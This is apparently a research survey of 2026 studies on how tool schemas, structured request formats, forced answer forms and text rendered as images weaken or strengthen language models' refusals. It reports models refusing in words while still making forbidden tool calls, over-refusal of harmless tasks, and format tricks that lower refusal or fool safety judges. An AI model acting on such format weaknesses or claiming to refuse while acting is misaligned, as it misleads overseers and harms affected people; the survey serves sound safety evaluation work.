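Layout is only one of many differences between these inputs. The agent input is also longer, describes the model as an agent, and gives it something to do. The two percentages cover only harmful requests, so Llama may have become more compliant with all requests. A uniform shift would not change the AUROC, but the AUROC along the refusal direction from chat fell from 0.927 on chat inputs to 0.740 on agent inputs.

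### Adding the parts of the agent prompt

To find out which part was responsible, Pan and colleagues added the role description, the tool-use instructions and the tool descriptions one after another. On each of three models, they scored the same held-out requests along the direction they had computed from that model's chat inputs. They then changed the tool descriptions in two ways, shown in the rows marked "flattened" and "scrambled".

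| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat + role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Chat + role description + tool-use instructions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Full agent input, schema-formatted tools | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Full agent input, flattened tools | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Full agent input, schema kept, meaning scrambled | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
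| Chat padded to the length of the agent input | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

The role description made almost no difference, and the tool-use instructions caused a drop of 0.03 to 0.04 in each model. The tool descriptions caused the largest drop in every model, a further 0.151 for Llama, 0.077 for Qwen and 0.070 for Mistral, or about 0.10 on average. Pan and colleagues report an average drop of 0.136, but they measure it from the chat baseline, so their figure includes the effects of the role description and tool-use instructions.

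To control for length, the researchers padded the chat input with harmless role descriptions. Scores fell by less than 0.02 for Llama and Mistral but by 0.034 for Qwen, so length alone might explain almost a third of Qwen's total decline.

### The same tools as a plain list

A weather tool shows what flattening does. The schema-formatted version might be:

```
{"name": "get_forecast",
 "description": "Return the forecast for one city.",
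 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "city": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the city"},
     "days": {"type": "integer", "description": "Days ahead"}},
   "required": ["city"]}}
```

The flattened version keeps the names and explanations and drops the rest:

```
get_forecast(city, days)
- Return the forecast for one city.
- city: name of the city
- days: days ahead
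```

For the scrambled version, the researchers left the schema intact and replaced the meaningful words with pronounceable nonsense of about the same length. For example, "get_forecast" might become "pel_drovanic".

Flattening raised the AUROC in all three models. Llama and Qwen came within 0.02 of their scores with no tool descriptions, and Mistral slightly exceeded its own. Scrambling the meaning had little effect. The AUROC rose by 0.036 for Llama and 0.012 for Mistral, and fell by 0.016 for Qwen. Some of these differences are too small to interpret, because an AUROC in this range has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 with 120 harmful and 120 harmless requests. Comparing inputs on the same requests is more precise, but Llama's gain of 0.145 from flattening is still much more certain than Qwen's gain of 0.059.

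This is a better test of layout than most because the user's words and the model stay fixed, every harmful request has a harmless counterpart, and the researchers changed layout and meaning separately. If tool content had caused the effect, those last two manipulations would have produced the opposite pattern. The results fit the idea that schemas cue the model to execute.

The experiment did not test a flattened list of nonsense words. Nonsense words might themselves lower the AUROC, which could have hidden a benefit from removing the tools' meaning in the scrambled schema. The plain lists may also have contained more information than the schemas. In the weather example that Pan and colleagues print, the plain version explains both arguments, while the JSON gives only their types. If the descriptions used in the experiment differed in the same way, flattening them added a little meaning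 as well as removing syntax.

### What the separation score can and cannot tell

Using one direction from chat for every input makes the rows comparable, but the score can then fall for two reasons. Harmful and harmless requests may become harder to separate, or they may remain separable along a different direction. For Llama, Pan and colleagues also computed a direction from agent inputs, which raised the score on those inputs from 0.740 to 0.834, recovering about half of the fall from 0.927. Flattened tools look more like chat, so some of their recovery could also come from the chat direction fitting them better.

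The ablation also omits the refusal rate with flattened tools, which is the number that matters most here. The behavioural evidence is less direct. The researchers restored some refusals by steering Llama's activations against the average change that schemas produce. Their safeguard, SafeKeep, which judges requests alongside flattened descriptions, also refused more often than a version that kept the schemas. But a better internal signal does not necessarily lead to safe behaviour. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), restoring a weakened refusal signal reversed only a minority of unsafe tool calls in four of five models.

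This experiment changes the layout of the tool descriptions, not the request, so even a perfect version could not show how a model treats a harmful request that arrives as JSON.

### Refusal when tools are visible

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, measured refusal itself on eight open models. They used tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, without changing the text. The baseline was an ordinary chat prompt that asked for a prose answer. One variant added a system prompt describing an autonomous assistant with tools but supplied no tools. Two other variants supplied tools but still asked for a prose answer. In one of these two, the system prompt urged the model to use the tools. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

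| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible | Tools visible, prompt urges use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 |
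| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 |

The agent prompt alone had little consistent effect, much like the role description in the ablation. Making tools visible lowered refusal in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. An explicit order to call a tool lowered it further. The size of the effect varies widely among models that refuse almost everything in chat, so a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicts what it will do with tools.

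The experiment does not isolate the effect of the schema, because showing the tools added content, length and JSON syntax at once. The visible tools included seven general ones, such as sending an email or deleting a file, plus the function needed for the harmful task. Repeating the two conditions with flattened tool descriptions would provide the refusal rate missing from Pan and colleagues' ablation.

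Two other things affect how to interpret the drop in refusals. First, Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to identify refusals in chat, but checked for a call to the target function when tools were visible. Second, the models were very cautious in chat. By the same definition of refusal, the eight models refused between 23% and 61% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks there, perhaps partly because the tasks need tools that a chat model lacks. Some of the drop could therefore be a reduction in over-refusal. Only the matching rates on harmless tasks with tools visible would show whether it is.

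Larger commercial models seem less sensitive to layout. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on harmful requests that combine an image with text. The tests varied whether the models had tools and whether the system prompt was one or two plain sentences or a longer set of bulleted steps. Switching from the short prompt to the longer bulleted one raised the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse by 0.1 percentage points without tools and 0.5 with them. Adding tools raised it by 3.8 points with the short prompt and 4.2 with the long one.

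This is close to a null result for layout, but the layout tested was only mildly unusual. Bullets in a system prompt are far more familiar than a nested schema, and the longer prompt also added instructions, such as describing the image first. Tools had a real effect, but it was small compared with the drops in the open models.

Takehi and colleagues also looked at requests that a model had refused without tools. When the model had tools but called none, it still refused nearly all of these requests, and it refused less often with each extra call. This may not conflict with the finding that merely seeing tools weakens refusal, because a model that refuses at once does not need to call a tool. The absence of calls may therefore be a result of refusal rather than a cause of it.

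### Requests written as JSON, YAML and XML

*Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models*, an April 2026 preprint on the repository Zenodo, is the most direct test of structured requests. It compares malicious requests in prose with word-matched versions in five formats on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how each format could record the city in the weather question and how refusal compared with prose.

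| Format | The city field | Refusal compared with prose |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | `"city": "Oslo"` | Substantially lower |
| YAML | `city: Oslo` | Substantially lower |
| TOML | `city = "Oslo"` | Substantially lower |
| S-expression | `(city Oslo)` | Substantially lower |
| XML | `<city>Oslo</city>` | The exception |

XML is as structured as the other formats, with named fields and nesting, and its tags add more symbols than YAML's single colon. If structure alone weakened refusal, XML should have weakened it too. The result also fits poorly with the simple coverage explanation, which predicts the widest gaps for formats that are common in pretraining text and rare in safety data. XML is very common on the web, while S-expressions, a notation from the Lisp family of programming languages, are not. Coverage could still explain the result if safety data include many XML-style tags. That is plausible,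 since people often use tags to mark off parts of a long prompt, but outsiders cannot check it.

Another possibility is that the model associates JSON, YAML and TOML with configuration files, which exist for software to act on. The preprint's analysis is in line with this idea, since it contrasts "config" formats with prose inside the model. S-expressions fit less well, although they too usually contain code. An experimenter could test this explanation by putting the same request in a structured format that people read and machines rarely execute, such as a library catalogue record. If the explanation is right, the model should still refuse.

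The preprint also reports lower refusal when the test was repeated on Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3 Medium. When models stopped refusing, some model families complied and others gave evasive answers. For the evasive ones, the drop in refusal overstates the danger.

Despite the word "Frontier" in the title, all three models are small and date from 2024. The preprint's replication pipeline also includes the guard model Llama Guard 3. If the guard receives the structured request along with the response, the layout could affect its classification as well as the tested model's behaviour. Giving the guard the original prose request instead would avoid this problem.

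### One tool call in four notations

Layout clearly influences some classifiers. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested eleven guards that approve or block an agent's next action. It presented the same action as a JSON tool call, a line of Python, a shell command and an English sentence, leaving the user's request and the earlier conversation unchanged. For the Python and shell versions, a program converted each action and then converted it back, and only those that exactly matched the original were kept. Two placebos, adding spaces after the action and adding an unused tool definition, measured how often a guard changed its verdict after an irrelevant edit.

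This experiment matched its versions more closely than any of the others, and the verdicts of the strongest general-purpose models hardly changed. On 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that encounter malicious instructions in their data, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts for JSON and both code versions. When the actions were written as shell commands, Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 2.5 percentage points more of the harmless ones and missed one more of the 352 unsafe ones.

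Four of the five specialized guards blocked many more actions when the notation was unfamiliar, whereas the small chat models blocked fewer. TS-Guard, which was trained on JSON calls, wrongly blocked 7.8% of harmless actions in JSON and 29% of the same actions written as shell commands. It also caught 6.6 percentage points more of the unsafe actions, but its overall accuracy, with harmful and harmless actions weighted equally, fell from 0.903 to 0.829. For the other three guards that became stricter, the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked rose by 27 to 47 percentage points.

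Training on JSON does not by itself explain the change, because StepGuard was also trained on JSON calls and its results barely changed. Because they had only five specialized guards to compare, Demirkiran and Ernstberger decline to say which property makes the difference.

The comparison between JSON and English is the most relevant to structured requests. Seven guards could read the English version, and for all of them the rate of changed verdicts was within 3 points of the placebo. Small average changes can still favor one format. On AgentDojo, Llama 4 Maverick caught 6.9 points more unsafe actions in English than in JSON, and TS-Guard caught 4.3 points more. Neither did better in English on the AgentHarm steps, so this is weak evidence that JSON makes models worse at recognizing harm. Guards also differ from chat models because they are instructed to look for danger, and they judge someone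 else's action instead of deciding whether to help.

### CSV, Markdown and tables as text

Researchers have compared text table formats using harmless questions, but they do not seem to have tested whether models refuse harmful requests in CSV (comma-separated values) or Markdown tables as often as they refuse the same requests written as ordinary sentences.

*LTEM* (2026) proposes a new table notation and tests it against CSV, HTML, LaTeX and two kinds of Markdown. Refusals made up less than 0.5% of wrong answers in every format. Table syntax alone evidently does not trigger over-refusal, at least on routine questions about data. But refusals were so rare that no format could have lowered the rate much, so this result gives no evidence about harmful requests.

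The accuracy scores are more useful because they help show whether a model can read the layout. Accuracy was between 0.808 and 0.812 for CSV, HTML and Markdown, but 0.777 for LaTeX, which also led to far more invalid answers. If a future test found that models refused harmful requests less often in CSV than in Markdown, poor reading would be an unlikely reason. The same result for LaTeX would be hard to interpret without a control for how well the models read it.

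Developers also use Markdown in the instructions they write for their models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 instructions, in Markdown or in plain text, and counted how many they followed. Four models showed no reliable difference between the formats. The fifth, Qwen 35B, did slightly better with plain text at most of the list lengths, including by 4.8 points with 160 instructions. Refusing is a different task from following a list of instructions, but these results give developers little reason to expect that formatting safety rules as Markdown headings and bullets will weaken them.

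## Experiments where the answer must take a fixed form

Experiments with JSON requests and tool schemas change what a model reads, but many applications also restrict what it may write. A support tool could send the model an ordinary question about how to deal with the frozen Python process and require a JSON reply with one field, "action", whose value must be "wait", "stop" or "restart". The request has an ordinary layout, so any effect on refusal must come from the required answer format.

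None of the support tool's three values means "I won't help with this", so there is no valid way to decline. A fourth value, "decline", would provide one. Experiments can therefore vary how strictly the form applies and whether it includes a way to decline. A second multiple-choice study, after the one by Epifantsev and colleagues, shows that refusals become steadily rarer as the prompt becomes more restrictive.

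### One harmful question in seven forms

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, tested 14 models on 300 harmful questions, 60 for each of five kinds of harm. Annotators wrote the questions in Chinese, and native speakers proofread the English translations. Each question has four answer options, all harmful. The researchers gave each model every question in seven forms, starting with the question alone and making the prompt more demanding each time.

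They report two rates. The general rate counts a response as harmful if it helps with the request, or if it chooses or defends a harmful option with more than just the option's letter. The strict rate counts only responses with workable steps or with information that makes the harm substantially easier. The table gives the strict rate in percent, averaged over the models.

| Form of the prompt | Chinese | English |
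|---|---|---|
| Open question | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Options listed | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Labelled as multiple choice | 20.7 | 23.7 |
| Choice required | 35.4 | 33.4 |
| Choice and reasons required | 53.4 | 51.7 |
| Procedure also required | 33.4 | 47.6 |
| Better method also invited | 31.6 | 44.1 |

Listing the options added only 3 to 5 points, while each of the next three steps added roughly 10 to 18. Part of the rise at the fifth form may come from the measure itself. A single-letter response cannot contain workable steps, so more responses can count toward the strict rate when the prompt asks for reasons.

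The rate then falls when the prompt demands a procedure, by 20 points in Chinese but only 4 in English. The difference between the languages is clear in Llama 3.1 8B, whose strict rate dropped from 70.3% to 6.0% in Chinese and from 64.0% to 38.7% in English. A demand for a procedure probably resembles the harmful requests in ordinary safety data more closely than a quiz question does, which would explain why some refusals return.

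The averages also hide very large differences between models. These are strict rates for seven of them, again in percent.

| Model | Chinese, open | Chinese, choice and reasons | English, open | English, choice and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 30.0 | 0.3 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0 | 68.7 | 0.7 | 91.7 |
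| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.0 | 81.3 | 2.7 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 | 70.3 | 4.0 | 64.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3 | 91.3 | 42.3 | 76.0 |

DeepSeek V3.2 was as safe as Claude Sonnet 4 on the open questions but among the worst models on the forced choice. Safety on open questions therefore does not guarantee safety on forced choices, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not do well on every set of questions. Chen and colleagues had three models write another 900 questions in Chinese. On those that GPT-5 wrote, the general rate when the prompt required a choice with reasons was 82.7% for GPT-5 itself and 99.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 5.3% for each on the open versions. Most of the increase appeared when the prompt listed the options without requiring a choice, so the options that GPT-5 wrote seem to matter more here than pressure to choose.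 The researchers did not calculate the strict rate for these questions. If the options were milder or more ambiguous than the human-written ones, choosing one would count as harmful while giving little real help.

### What the multiple-choice design mixes together

The forms differ in how firmly the prompt instructs the model and how much elaboration it calls for, and Chen and colleagues say that the design does not isolate one cause. Their extra tests on GPT-4o partly separate the causes. On the Chinese questions, the general rate was 1.0% for the open question, 1.3% with the options listed, 8.7% with an instruction to answer and explain but no options, and 31.0% with both the instruction and the options. The two together had a much larger effect than either alone. The tests cover only one model, and the prompts differ in other small ways, but the results are evidence against attributing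 the effect to just the instruction or just the options.

Harmful options also put harmful content into the prompt, so the model only has to elaborate on it. To check whether the multiple-choice format was the problem, the researchers replaced the options with harmless ones. The strict rate on four models fell from 27–71% to at most 2%, which shows that the judge was not counting every multiple-choice answer as harmful. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of pressure to choose, because a model can obey safely by picking a harmless option.

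GPT-4o's choices also depended on the content of the options. When the researchers shuffled the options, it chose the same one as before in 66.7% of the cases where it complied both times, compared with 25% expected by chance.

### Adding a way to decline

Adding a fifth option that let the model refuse removed most of the problem in five of the six models tested. The general rate on the English questions fell from 96.7% to 6.7% for DeepSeek V3.2, from 66.0% to 1.0% for Qwen3-Max and from 34.3% to 1.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, already below 5%, fell below 1%. Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. It chose the refusal option in only 2% of cases, although it refused in its own words in another third.

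A refusal option gives a model a place to refuse, but it also indicates that refusing is allowed. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a safety preamble (an added system prompt) without changing the list of options, the rate fell to the same 1.3%. GPT-4o could therefore refuse without a refusal option when prompted to. No software prevented any of the 14 models from writing "no", so the missing option probably worked as a hint about what kind of reply was expected.

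The distinction matters little to developers, because adding an option is easy and requires no training, unlike the fine-tuning that Chen and colleagues also tested in a small trial. The published comparison covers only harmful questions, so developers would still want to know whether the extra option makes a model decline harmless ones.

### Requested and enforced formats

A prompt can ask for JSON, or the software that runs the model can make anything else impossible. The second method is constrained decoding. A model writes one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes how serving software works out which tokens the format permits at that point and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity. In terms of probabilities,

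p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over permitted tokens u, if t is permitted, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the support tool now accepts only "stop", "wait" and "decline". Without a required format, the model would give a 70% probability to "I", the start of "I need more detail first", 20% to "stop", 6% to "wait" and 4% to "decline". The format forbids "I", so the software removes it and rescales the others to 67% for "stop", 20% for "wait" and 13% for "decline". "Stop" is now the likely answer, even though the model would probably have asked for more detail and the schema includes a way to decline.

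An enforced schema does not always prevent the model from refusing. If one field accepts free text, the model can write its refusal there and the JSON remains valid. The risk of blocking a refusal is greatest where a field accepts only a number or a value from a fixed list.

Several studies, mostly on harmless tasks, test requesting a format separately from enforcing it, and they disagree about which matters more. In *The Format Tax* (2026), six open models averaged 61.5% on reasoning tasks when they answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by −3.4 to +5.7 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B is often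 used in refusal research, and a loss of ability that large would make its refusals under an enforced schema very hard to interpret without a harmless control task.

Format can also change which answer a model gives when no answer is wrong. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree". Requesting JSON made the models' answers more alike. The study measured this with surprisal, which is higher when a model's answer is unusual among those of the other models. On the 36 models that supported enforcement of the format, average surprisal fell from 1.79 bits in plain chat to 1.56 when JSON was requested and 1.53 when it was enforced, so the request accounted for nearly all of the drop. XML had about the same effect as JSON, while YAML and CSV had no reliable effect. In the Zenodo preprint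 on structured requests, YAML lowered refusal along with JSON, and XML was the exception. That preprint varied the format of the request rather than the answer, and the mismatch suggests that findings about one should not be assumed to apply to the other.

### Declining inside a required format

Cases where models decline for reasons other than harm give a closer comparison. *PhantomFill* (2026) gave models forms with required fields that they could not fill in honestly. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus mostly avoided inventing answers by writing prose where the prompt demanded JSON, Haiku in 40 of 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53. Software that expects JSON would treat such a reply as a crash, and a developer might well fix the crash by enforcing the schema, which would remove the honest answer. Only a frontier model whose schema included an explicit way to decline produced neither invented answers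 nor format errors.

*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) measures how enforcing a fixed answer form affects models asked to pick one of ten tools, or answer "None" if no tool fits. Three small Qwen3 models received identical prompts in English and Korean, and "None" was always a permitted answer. Compared with free answers, enforcement lowered correct use of "None" in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and reliably raised it in none. It also improved the choice of tool when one did fit. Enforcement therefore made the models more likely to name a tool, whether or not one was suitable.

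The damage to an answer also depended on how much probability the mask removed. Lee found that the removed share strongly predicted the damage when it was above about 48%, but did not predict it below that level. This fits the arithmetic of the support-tool example.

Lee also shows why comparing only free and enforced answers can mislead. An enforced format usually stops the answer early as well as restricting its words. In Korean, the smallest model lost 20.0 points when its answer was stopped after one line and regained 19.5 when its words were also restricted, mostly because unreadable output became readable. A two-way comparison would have shown almost no effect. The models are tiny, with at most 4 billion parameters. With enforcement, the largest lost about 9 points in English and none in Korean, so the problem may fade in bigger models.

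*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) is closer to a safety test. It studies agents that take food orders and should reject any order that conflicts with the customer's own stated allergy or restriction, such as a request for cheese sauce after asking for no dairy. For Llama 3.1 8B, moving from a prompt alone to a JSON schema reduced unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%. Gemma-2-2B produced valid records every time under the schema but still accepted 41.7% of unsafe orders, so valid output does not show that a model judged the order well.

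*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) reports that enforcing a grammar can itself weaken safety on harmful requests. No published study seems to test the same harmful requests with the output format left free, requested or enforced, while also varying whether the schema includes a way to decline. That experiment, with harmless counterparts added, could be built from existing parts and would show how much of the effect comes from the format instruction, from enforcement and from the lack of a way to decline.

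### Refusing in words while calling the tool

A tool call also has a fixed form. The model writes a tool's name and arguments in a set syntax, and software carries out the call. But a model with tools can usually reply in prose instead, so a harmful call does not usually mean that the model had no way to refuse.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether a model that refuses in prose also refrains from the action. They gave six models simulated tools in fields such as finance, law and medicine, and collected 17,420 usable runs, most of them adversarial and the rest legitimate controls. They used fixed rules to check each run for forbidden tool calls and a phrase-matcher to check the final message for a refusal. In all six models, some runs contained both a forbidden call and a refusal. Even when the system prompt stressed safety, this happened in 219 of about 4,500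 adversarial runs.

GPT-5.2 had the widest gap between what it refused in words and what it did. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, it refused in words in 266 runs but still made a forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79.3%). The rate was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other models fell in between.

This could be a late refusal rather than a contradiction, because the phrase-matcher checked only the last message, after all tool calls had finished. A model could fetch records, recognize a problem on seeing them and then decline to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira accept that they cannot always tell late refusals from contradictions. If the tool sends money or deletes files, a refusal after the call is too late to prevent harm.

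Differences between the models' overall scores need similar care. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of adversarial runs, compared with 21–33% for the other models. But Claude called no tools in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, the six models avoided forbidden ones only 11–24% of the time. Claude's lead therefore came mostly from not calling tools, which may reflect caution about the request or a weaker tendency to use tools. The rules flagged none of Claude's 648 legitimate control runs, but they would not detect a failure to help.

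*Behavior Beyond Text* compares separate runs with and without tools. When given tools, Command R 7B made an unsafe call for 9.8% of the harmful requests it refused in chat. The figure was 22.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and 51.9% for Qwen3-14B. The wording differs somewhat between the two versions of each request, since the tool versions name specific tools. Command R's figure is low because it rarely called tools. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

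Counting only tool calls can mislead in the other direction, by making a model look safer than it is. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models a tool that fetches a web page. Mistral 7B called the tool for 7.8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2% of them, mostly using information from its training. It was able to use the tool, since it fetched the same pages 95.3% of the time when asked to summarize them. Across the seven models, a written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the calls made for harmful requests. A safety score for an agent therefore has to cover both its written answers and its tool calls.

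### Explanations and working code

Requests can also differ in the kind of answer they ask for, such as an explanation of how a program works or the program itself. The coding models that Young and Moody describe refused to give harmful explanations more often than they refused to write the matching code. Yet the code is more dangerous, because working code can do damage at once, while someone with an explanation still has to write the program.

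*Code as a Weapon* (2026) points out that mixing requests for explanations with requests for code makes refusal rates almost meaningless. For example, a model that refuses 95% of requests for harmful explanations and 40% of requests for harmful code would have a refusal rate of 84% on a test set with four explanations for every program, but 51% on a set with the proportions reversed.

It is less clear whether the gap is an effect of form. The two requests are not strictly matched, because "explain" and "write" are different operations. Nawal and colleagues found that neutralizing the operation in a harmful request, the part that states what the model should do, changed the rate of tool calls by 19 points, while neutralizing the topic changed it by 8. A fairer test of form would ask for the same procedure once as numbered steps in English and once as code, at the same level of detail. The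 models in that benchmark are also coding specialists, trained extensively to answer with code, so a general assistant might show a smaller gap.

### When the form of an answer changes the verdict

All these comparisons need a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful, and the answers differ in form by design. If the form affects the judge's decisions, the results reflect the judge's behavior as well as the model's.

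*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested judges directly by adding a fixed piece of text before or after each of 600 stored replies, half of them harmful and half refusals. The replies themselves stayed the same, so any change in verdict was the judge's error. The study also had most of the judges score the same inputs repeatedly, to measure how often their verdicts changed when the input was identical.

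Most of the eight judges gave consistent verdicts, but two had specific weaknesses. Placing a short refusal before harmful text led GPT-4o-mini to change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.5% when it was given the same input again. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4% with the same refusal. Llama Guard 4 changed 12.3% after a preface with a claim of educational purpose. A stricter grading prompt, with instructions to ignore tone and framing, reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate to 1.7%, so the instructions to the judge matter about as much as the choice of judge.

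The added texts were sentences, not JSON or tables, so these rates do not apply directly to structured answers. However, structured answers can show the same pattern of a refusal followed by harmful content. For example, a JSON record may have a warning in its first field and full instructions in its second, or a model may decline in words and then call the tool anyway.

Judge error probably does not explain the main rise in the multiple-choice results. To produce it, the judge would have to mark about half of all harmless answers as harmful in one format and hardly any in another. When Zhou and colleagues added text that made refusals sound dangerous, the language-model judges wrongly changed at most 2.3% of verdicts. Chen and colleagues also used three differently worded judge prompts for the general rate and checked a sample of 300 responses by hand. All three prompts went to GPT-4o, though,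 so agreement among them would not reveal a bias in the model itself. Gaps of two or three points between formats are much more doubtful.

Simple refusal detectors that check only an answer's opening words can also report a drop in refusals that did not happen. Takehi and colleagues looked at harmful requests that models refused both with and without image tools. Without tools, 55.6% of the final answers opened with a direct refusal. With tools, only 37.4% did, and 52.3% began by describing the image.

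Before comparing models, researchers can check whether an answer's format affects the judge's verdict. They can take stored answers with known labels, put each one into every format the experiment uses, and count how often the verdict changes. If the judge changes 5% of its verdicts between prose and JSON, a five-point difference in refusal rate between the two formats may come entirely from the judge.

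## Experiments with text shown as an image

JSON records and tool schemas reach a model as text, but a screenshot, a scanned form or a slide saved as a picture reaches it as pixels, and the model has to read the words in it. Researchers have compared refusal in these two cases several times. In some experiments, models refused much less when the input included a picture, and in others they refused much more.

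### How a vision-language model reads rendered text

When someone types a request, software splits it into tokens and gives the model a learned list of numbers for each one. When the request is an image, an image encoder divides it into small squares and turns them into lists of numbers. A connector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the resulting visual tokens join the typed tokens in one sequence. The network has to recover the words from the visual tokens while it works on its answer, because no step transcribes the text.

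Zhang and colleagues counted 64 visual tokens for a blank 256×256-pixel image in Qwen3-VL-8B and 2,304 for a 1,536×1,536-pixel one, or one token per 32×32-pixel square. Each square might hold two or three letters in a 20-pixel font. Some systems pack text much more tightly. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) presents a document-reading model that can recover more than ten text tokens from each visual token.

*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR on sentences and words that no longer made sense. Its accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%, because it had been filling in words that fitted the context rather than reading all of the text from the pixels. If general assistants do the same, they could turn a blurred request into a fluent but slightly different one, and a sensible-looking answer would not prove that the model had read the picture correctly.

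Font and resolution also affect how well models read text in images. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), accuracy on rendered text varied by up to 47 percentage points depending on the font and was lowest for handwriting. Most models also did much worse below half the original resolution. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking performed almost the same on typed and rendered text when the font was large or standard.

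Resizing an image can change which words a model reads. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, laid sharply outlined text over softly shaded text in 300 images. At 512 by 512 pixels, most of the six closed models read the outlined text almost as well as people did, but they hardly ever read all of the shaded text, which people could also read. At 64 by 64 pixels, the models read the shaded text well but could not read the outlined text. Services often resize images before a model processes them, so the model does not always receive the image at the size the researcher uploaded.

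*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) reports that safety can weaken as image quality falls, even while the model can still read the text. Researchers therefore need to check that the model can read the text and also keep image quality the same across conditions.

### Separating attachment, legibility and layout

With a screenshot of a table instead of a typed sentence, the model has an image attached, has to read the words from pixels, and finds them arranged in rows and columns. Two intermediate conditions, B and C below, would separate these effects:

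| Condition | Typed text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| A | The full request as a sentence | None |
| B | The full request as a sentence | Blank |
| C | A neutral reference to the image | The request as a plain sentence |
| D | A neutral reference to the image | The request as a table |

If R is the refusal rate in each condition, the total change splits into three parts:

R(D) − R(A) = [R(B) − R(A)] + [R(C) − R(B)] + [R(D) − R(C)]

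Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests sent as text, 90% when an image is attached, 76% when the words are moved into the image, and 70% when the words in the image are arranged as a table. Attaching an image raises the refusal rate by 10 points, moving the words into it lowers the rate by 14, and arranging them as a table lowers it by another 6. A researcher who compared only the first and last conditions would see a fall of 10 points and might wrongly blame all of it on the table.

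Legibility mostly affects the middle term. Asking the model to transcribe each image in a separate run would show how much of that term comes from misreading. The table needs its own reading check, because a model that reads sentences well may still mix up a table's cells.

No published study seems to have run all four conditions on the same requests. Existing experiments cover parts of the first three, and almost none test the step from C to D.

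### Refusal with a blank image

Zhang and colleagues measured the step from A to B in their blank-image experiment. They tested neutral instructions, borderline prompts that sound harmful but deserve an answer, and harmful requests. Each result in the table covers 100 prompts and gives the percentage without an image, then with the blank image.

| Model | Neutral prompts refused | Borderline prompts refused | Harmful requests answered |
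|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 → 5 | 53 → 82 | 2 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 → 2 | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1 → 3 | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |
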